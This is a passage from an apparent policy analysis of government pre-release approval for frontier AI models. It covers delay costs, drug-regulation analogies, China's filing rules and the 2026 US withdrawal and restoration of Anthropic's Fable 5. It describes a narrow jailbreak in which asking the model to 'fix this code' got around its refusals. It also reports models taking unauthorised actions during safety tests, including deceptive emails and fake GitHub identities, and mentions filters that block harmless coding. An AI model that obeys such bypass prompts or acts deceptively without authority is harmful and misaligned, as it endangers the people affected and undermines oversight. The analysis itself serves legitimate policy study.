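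The minimum can also rise as practice improves. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted all the best practices from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices is already in at least one company's framework, so it is hard to dismiss them all as impossible. If regulators regularly turned the best practices into requirements, a company that invented a good safeguard would know that its rivals would soon have to pay for it too. But companies might become wary of trying expensive safeguards for fear of being required to keep them permanently. Regulators could ease that fear by letting a company replace a required safeguard with another that works at least as well.

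Regulators could also measure crowding out directly. Before a rule takes effect, they could record how many safety tests each developer runs beyond those the rule will require, and how many of its staff do safety work other than compliance. A year later, they could count both again. With only about five frontier developers, the comparison wouldn't be conclusive, but a sharp fall in either count at the most careful company would be a reason to change the rule.

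## What delay costs and what it buys

Rules that require more testing usually delay release. While an authority decides whether to approve Tern, the model from the fictional developer Saltmarsh, the public version can neither harm nor help anyone.

The authority can err by releasing a harmful model or by holding back a useful one. Under a stricter standard, it releases fewer harmful models but holds back more of the useful ones. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, but it takes time to collect, and people go without Tern in the meantime.

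### How strict an authority should be

Suppose the authority thinks there is a probability p that Tern is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous Tern would do harm H, and keeping a safe one off the market would cost the public benefits worth B. Releasing Tern has the lower expected loss if

p × H < (1 − p) × B

which means

p < B/(B + H)

If B is $1 billion and H is $9 billion, the authority should release Tern whenever it puts the chance of danger below 10%. If H is $999 billion, the limit falls to 0.1%.

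More often, the authority has to decide whether to spend another month testing. Suppose a month without Tern costs the public $20 million if the model is safe, and a month of tests would catch 30% of dangerous models. With p at 1%, the extra month reduces expected harm by 0.003 × H. If H is $1 billion, the reduction is $3 million, and the wait isn't worth it. If H is $100 billion, the reduction is $300 million, and the wait is worth it. Much of the disagreement over 30-day reviews is probably about H.

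Drug regulators face the same choice with better numbers. The usual standard for a clinical trial gives a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, worked out what that chance ought to be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title sets out the method:

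1. Score harm to a patient from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on average.
2. Score each disease on the same scale, using the deaths and disability it causes despite existing treatments.
3. Assume even odds that a new drug works.
4. Count the cost of the trial itself. Some patients in it may take a useless drug, and if the drug works, everyone else with the disease has to wait for it. Each patient added to the treatment group (and matched by one in the comparison group) costs 0.004% as much as rejecting a working drug outright.
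5. Find the trial size and pass mark that give the lowest total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

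These figures come from the working paper. In the final version, Isakov and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer has much more to lose from missing a good drug than from taking a useless one, so the usual 2.5% is far too strict. It is too lax for prostate cancer, which has better treatments. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the usual standard would suit a disease that was both rare and mild, with about 15,000 to 25,000 patients and a severity of 0.02 to 0.04.

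An AI authority would find this hard to copy. The FDA can accept more risk from a pancreatic cancer drug because most people who take it have pancreatic cancer. A single decision would release Tern to hospitals, programmers and criminals at the same time, and an early release might benefit some people and hurt others. There is also no equivalent of the 0.07 for a frontier model, since nobody has records of catastrophes to average. An authority could still vary its standard by function, for example by letting Saltmarsh sell Tern as a writing assistant while tests of its hacking abilities continued.

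### Drugs that came late and drugs that came early

The classic evidence on the downsides of approval comes from Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug as unsafe. The 1962 law removed the time limit, made companies prove that their drugs worked, and gave the agency control over how they ran trials. The average number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

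To see whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the law, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the law. He also found that American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. He concluded that, because of the law, patients lost far more in benefits from good drugs than they saved on useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

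The drop is too large to dismiss, but his model rests on only 15 years of data. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, although the model accounts for nearly all of that decline. The article leaves out any effect on drug safety, the benefit supporters of AI approval care about most.

Critics of AI approval prefer the example of beta blockers, which treat heart conditions and high blood pressure. The FDA approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. *Out of Control* cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* adds that the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while British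 patients kept getting new ones.

Patients probably died because of these delays, but how many is uncertain. Once propranolol was on sale for one condition, American doctors could legally prescribe it for others, so the approval dates overstate how long patients went without it. The Cato Institute article itself attributes the later fall in stroke deaths partly to a public education campaign. The delays also lasted years, and a 30-day delay to the same drug would cause roughly a thirty-sixth as many deaths as a three-year delay.

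*Out of Control* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. But the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, and the FDA's own review took an average of 19 months in 2001. The paper's stronger argument is that officials get the blame when an approved drug hurts people, while few people notice the deaths from a drug that arrives late. An authority with those incentives will be stricter than B/(B + H) would justify. But regulators can hurry when the harm from waiting is obvious. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

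Thalidomide, Geoffrey Hinton's example, is a better argument for approval than for the 1962 law. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. As Peltzman notes, the FDA had kept it off the American market under the older law, although some doctors received it for experimental use. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in EconLib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster and has caused deaths ever since. They seem right about the law's requirement to prove that a drug works, but its controls on trials did address the experimental use.

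The FDA stopped thalidomide by delaying it. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, asked the company for more data for over a year, until reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. The delay protected Americans largely because Europeans had taken the drug first. If every country had waited for the same paperwork, the delay alone might not have revealed the harm.

Reviewing too fast also has dangers. In the 1990s, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. It now promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline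 had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Because withdrawals are rare, the true figure could be from 1.3 to about 28, and FDA staff challenged some of the data.

Hard cases may take reviewers longer, which would also put more of the risky drugs near the deadline. But if rushing causes mistakes, a 30-day limit on AI reviews could cause them too, especially when several companies submit models in the same month. Letting the reviewer extend the deadline for a stated reason would reduce the pressure but make the wait less predictable.

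### The few months in which a model earns its money

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that AI developers can't absorb delays the way drug companies do. They recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay shortens that period. Ball has a tie to OpenAI, which would gain from fast releases, and he opens the essay by saying it doesn't express the company's views.

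A delay costs Saltmarsh less if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose Saltmarsh can charge a high price for Tern for 26 weeks, until a rival releases a better model. If only Saltmarsh faces a four-week review, it loses four of those weeks, or 15%. If the rival's model is also delayed by four weeks, Saltmarsh still gets its 26 weeks, but they start four weeks later. It pays four more weeks of interest on the money it borrowed to train Tern, and its customers wait four weeks longer for the model. A review that applies to everyone therefore costs developers much less than Ball's argument implies, unless it doesn't cover a strong competitor.

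Ball also warns that nobody will build a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies the government approves. This is a serious objection to the open-ended restrictions he was criticising in June 2026, but developers could still sell to everyone after a 30-day review.

Ball's argument about learning is harder to answer. He thinks developers can only find out which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use them. He found some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 too restrictive, and thinks experience with real users would have let the company loosen them without making the model less safe. Anthropic could have learned some of this by releasing the model to more and more people in stages, which would also have limited the damage from mistakes. But a small group of invited companies behaves differently from the public, and few of them will spend much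 time trying to get past the filters.

A delay before release can leave a developer with worse safeguards than it would have had by the same date without the delay. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. If Tern refuses too many questions about chemistry, Saltmarsh can fix the filter the following week. But if Tern helps someone release a pathogen, anything Saltmarsh learns from the mistake will come too late to prevent the harm.

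Castro's objection that approval becomes political also has some force. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the US defence department, and says it would have gone very differently if officials could easily have delayed all the company's releases. Castro expects companies under such a regime to compete on their standing with regulators instead of on the quality of their models.

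Governments can block a model without an approval law. In June, the United States used export controls to take Fable 5 away from the public for 18 days. Ball, who opposed that decision, says AI companies are starting to want clear rules, as the cryptocurrency industry did after its own conflict with the government. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit political interference more than leaving the power undefined, but they wouldn't eliminate it, because somebody would still have to judge whether an uncertain risk is acceptable.

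### Small developers and thresholds

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If an approval costs $5 million in staff, testing and legal advice, that is 1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 50% for one that earns $10 million. Out of Control argues that large companies can also survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers may not. An approval rule could therefore protect the leading developers from competition, which may be one reason some of them support it.

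Supporters answer with thresholds, such as the revenue and spending minimums in Anthropic's framework or the benchmark scores in Hassabis's. A revenue threshold would exempt a small company whose model was unusually good at hacking, while a capability threshold would include the company even though it might not be able to afford the required tests. A draft by California's expert group, quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Public funding for small developers' tests would solve part of the problem, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

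Thresholds may be less protective if frontier abilities keep getting cheaper. If only five companies reach a fixed capability score this year, fifty could reach it in a few years. Regulators would then have to decide whether those abilities were still dangerous or whether the world had adapted to them.

### Foreign models and weights anyone can download

An American approval rule can't stop a criminal from downloading a capable model made elsewhere. Castro compares such a rule to restricting encryption in mainstream American products, which would do little to keep encryption from determined criminals.

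ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The article argues that Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American releases, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If American companies hold a model back, their Chinese rivals have to wait for those answers too.

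ChinaTalk's main estimate, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, is that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk therefore expects longer release delays to preserve the actual gap, and perhaps widen it.

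The estimate for distillation has little evidence behind it, and the conclusion depends on how much copying still happens. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If so, holding a model back for longer would deprive Chinese companies of much less than estimated. They can also learn from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper with age.

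Delay could still shrink American companies' public lead over Chinese developers. If American companies released everything 30 days later and nothing else changed, that lead would fall from seven months to six. A six-month delay could nearly eliminate it until Chinese progress slowed. ChinaTalk accepts that American developers would lose some revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers.

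### China's own check before release

China, the source of many of the strongest downloadable models, already requires a check before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to clear the filing before they launch.

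The technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, mostly types of forbidden or harmful content, including political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests its service on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. Few Western proposals include a rule like the last one, which is a small protection against withholding something useful.

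The standard mentions malware and biological weapons as concerns but sets no test for them. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference has since recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its paper, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), had contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The rules set no public time limit for the review, which often takes several months. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. The regulator had listed 346 completed filings by the end of March 2025 and has listed more since.

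ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese companies nevertheless tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best ones in-house for months. One likely reason is that a Chinese company's domestic rivals have to file too, and most leading American chatbots aren't officially available in China, so few competitors can get ahead during the wait. The rules also cover public services within mainland China, so they are a weaker check on publishing weights for the rest of the world to download.

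China's experience therefore counts against the claim that any approval step will cripple a country's AI industry. We can learn much less from it about how burdensome a thorough examination of hacking or biological abilities would be, because the filing doesn't include one.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

If anyone will be able to download a similar model within a year, the value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give Mythos Preview, its model with exceptional hacking abilities, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, according to Engadget's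 *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that about 50 organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. Cloudflare, which helps run a large share of the world's websites, found about 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were serious.

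Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified about 6,200 flaws that looked serious. By late May it had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

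By November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had marked only 217 of them as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes. Some reports were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

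The 217 can't include every repair that Mythos made possible, since Mozilla alone made more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Organisations with their own security staff seem to have used the time well, while projects that rely on volunteers mostly got a longer list of things to fix. Another month's delay would do little for the volunteer projects unless somebody also paid for the repairs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

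A restricted release has dangers too. Attackers can study each patch to learn what was wrong with the old version, so anyone slow to install it becomes easier to attack. Companies with access also gain an advantage over those without it. Ball fears a future in which only groups that are already powerful can use the best AI, and Project Glasswing's first members included some of the largest companies in the world. Restricting access this way seems tolerable for a few months but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

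Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A developer with less money or a smaller lead might not have waited.

### Delaying a release and delaying development

A developer can use a model to build the next one before releasing it to the public. A month's review of Tern gives testers and defenders another month with it, but Saltmarsh can spend that month using Tern to write code for its successor. For people who mainly fear the arrival of much more powerful AI, delaying development matters more than delaying release.

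Even a delay to training may postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Anthropic is delaying training by six weeks, but its research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will set back their arrival by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, and he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

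The same group expects more from a waiting period before a new model can help with AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

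*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It is still longer than the wait itself, presumably because each model arrives a little late and so starts helping with the next one later.

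Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland calls the uncertainty high, and he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so he is unlikely to be satisfied with a few weeks. Still, the reasoning behind the small numbers is plausible, since delaying one training run leaves researchers free to work on everything else.

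The two to three days also don't measure how much safer Anthropic will be in January. Mathur reports that the company has set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. If that prevents a theft, the six weeks will have been worth far more than two to three days. Outsiders can't easily verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knew the original start date. But the company's October filing to sell shares disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

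The two kinds of delay also cause harm at different times. If Saltmarsh has to wait 60 days before releasing Tern, hospitals go without it for 60 days. If Saltmarsh can sell Tern at once but has to wait 60 days before using it for research, hospitals lose nothing now, but better models arrive later than they would have.

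## The United States in June 2026: two models withdrawn and restored

In June 2026, the US government forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model from public use, and later allowed the developer to restore it. This is the closest any episode has come to a test of government approval for such models, though officials used export law because no approval rule existed.

### An order that ruled out licensing

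The government was already testing some models before release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily agreeing to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, early access to their models. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Because Mythos was good at finding software flaws, the White House wanted more testing. It considered a 90-day review but settled on 30 days, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports.

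The result was the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to produce two things:

1. A classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are above it.
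2. A voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no further wait before public release. One clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but it limits only that section. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

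The order didn't create approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because testing was optional and nobody could refuse a release. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary rules tend to become requirements once most companies follow them. It also pointed out that developers might not know in advance whether a model exceeded a classified threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria.

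### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for repairing software flaws. The next day, Amodei published his essay calling for a government power to block releases.

Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

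| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Project Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Some US organisations | A small group of partners |
| 1 July | Everyone | Some US organisations | A small group of partners |

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, seems to have been the only outside expert to read the report. Her account appears in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the blogger thezvi. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. After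 several more steps by hand, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and one way to test the fix is to attack the flaw again. So a filter that blocks everything useful to an attacker will also block a lot of ordinary programming.

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models at the time. After it showed officials what the models could do, the officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal process, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company describes the officials' intervention as a request, not an order, but the government had just shut down a rival's best model. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model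 yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared the models after technical testing and talks with company executives, and that OpenAI set the general release for 9 July. That made the limited preview 13 days long.

### What the testers had looked for

Both companies had tested their models heavily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards, also looking for universal jailbreaks.

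Amazon's method was narrow, and Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks. So the tests missed a kind of jailbreak that nobody had claimed to rule out. Testers may not have asked Fable 5 to fix code of this kind, or may have done so and seen nothing worth reporting.

The bigger problem was that nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a failure. If a single narrow jailbreak is enough, probably every model fails. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They used the answers, along with other sources, to put together largely viable plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid. These dangers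 differed from those in Amazon's report, and the GAO ran too few trials to compare the four models, but the results show that Fable 5 was not the only model that could be jailbroken.

Anthropic argues that what Amazon obtained wasn't dangerous either. Less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit.

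Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris also concluded that the method should never have triggered export controls. The comparison supports only limited conclusions, however.

It shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not what Fable 5 would have done with the same request and harder code. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special. An official who wasn't sure of that could reasonably have wanted the gap closed first.

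### The government's reasons

The government has explained little of its reasoning in public. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and on 12 June Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest early account in a post quoted in The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". He questioned how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call the jailbreak minor.

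That would be a strong argument if the jailbreak had given people access to the weapon, but Anthropic and Moussouris deny that it did.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

The members had asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler pointed to CAISI when they pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis.

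Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought well of the safeguards but more senior officials still thought the remaining risk was too high. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the assessment. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and couldn't communicate with other agencies.

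General fears about AI may have mattered more than the details of Amazon's report. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, on the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks the possible harm is that great will want to act even on weak evidence.

### A stricter filter and a scale for jailbreaks

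Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Conditions and a threat of revocation are typical of a licence, and Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It wasn't clear which of the changes had satisfied officials.

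The main technical change was a new classifier, a filter that screens for requests like Amazon's. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors accounts for repeated misuse.

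The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin by setting its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent. The announcement gives no figure for the extra refusals, so it is impossible to say whether the change was worth it. If weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the security benefit was probably small.

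Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more in the long run. The company will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their research, and quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal scores four things:

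- **Capability gain:** how much further the jailbreak takes a user than tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Suppose each item gets a score from 1 to 5. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would get 1 for capability gain and 1 for breadth. It might get 2 for ease, because it involves manual steps, but 5 for discoverability, since anybody might type "fix this code". Adding the scores gives 9 out of 20, which sounds moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 10 out of 625, which sounds trivial. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model, and those were the questions in dispute in June. Still, with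 a shared scale, both sides would have had to say which of the four scores they disagreed about.

The June review also dealt only with the danger of people misusing a model. In July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important filters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Completely fixing Amazon's jailbreak would not have prevented these actions.

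### Was it licensing?

When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would create involuntary licensing in practice, and he took the events of June as confirmation. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within weeks, although Ball had expected officials without a safety standard to refuse every request for a general release. His main complaint stands, because no published standard explained either the restrictions or the approvals. He accepts that the government's worries about catastrophic risk are legitimate.

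Kessler's testimony supports the word "involuntary". When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but considers what happened in June worse in some ways. A formal regime has to give reasons that outsiders can criticise, offer some form of appeal, and stay within the powers Congress has given it. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press. The procedural argument is good, but it also strengthens the case for writing the power into law.

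The more favourable reading is that the government's power to withdraw a model led Anthropic to fix a fault. According to Sacks, a polite request had failed, and within three weeks of the letter Anthropic had a better filter and had promised closer cooperation. The blogger thezvi calls the jailbreak fake, but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, and that the White House needs to be able to demand this in an emergency.

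The intervention probably made the filter arrive sooner, but the public evidence suggests that the fault didn't justify taking the model from hundreds of millions of people. Even a correct decision would have harmed defenders, because Mythos 5's partners also lost the tool they were using to repair their software.

### Why a lawful regime could turn out differently

Export law was poorly suited to the task. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers, never its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. One provision the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

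The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. House members questioned the new use of export controls in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued five days later.

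The choice of law made the intervention broader. A rule about nationality led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't check who its users were. An authority with a proper statute could have ordered the company to disable Fable 5's software security functions for two weeks and leave the others running. It could also have acted before 9 June, when fewer people depended on the model.

Politics makes the episode even harder to interpret. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. IT Pro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with officials about frontier models in general, not Anthropic in particular. The government's request to OpenAI also suggests that it wasn't only pursuing its earlier dispute with Anthropic. But Anthropic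 received an order rather than a request, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference came from the jailbreak.

The events of June don't prove that approval works, nor do they prove that it fails, since the officials had no published standard, deadline or route of appeal. Staff expertise is also a concern, because Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI, and a statute that makes officials explain their decisions can't make them competent to judge a jailbreak.

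### The August framework and later releases

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although the June order had classified only the benchmarks and the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with invited companies. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

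Nolan learned some of the framework's contents from people familiar with the talks. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither term clearly. Developers can submit a model, in as close to its finished form as possible, for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. Meanwhile, the government holds the model in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access. If that means a company can't use its new model for research during the review, the framework would delay development as well as release, which few of the other proposals do.

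The review seems not to cover models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Some developers of such models expect to benefit from the lighter burden. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models because they look government-approved. That appearance would give false assurance if the review covers only hacking and similar threats.

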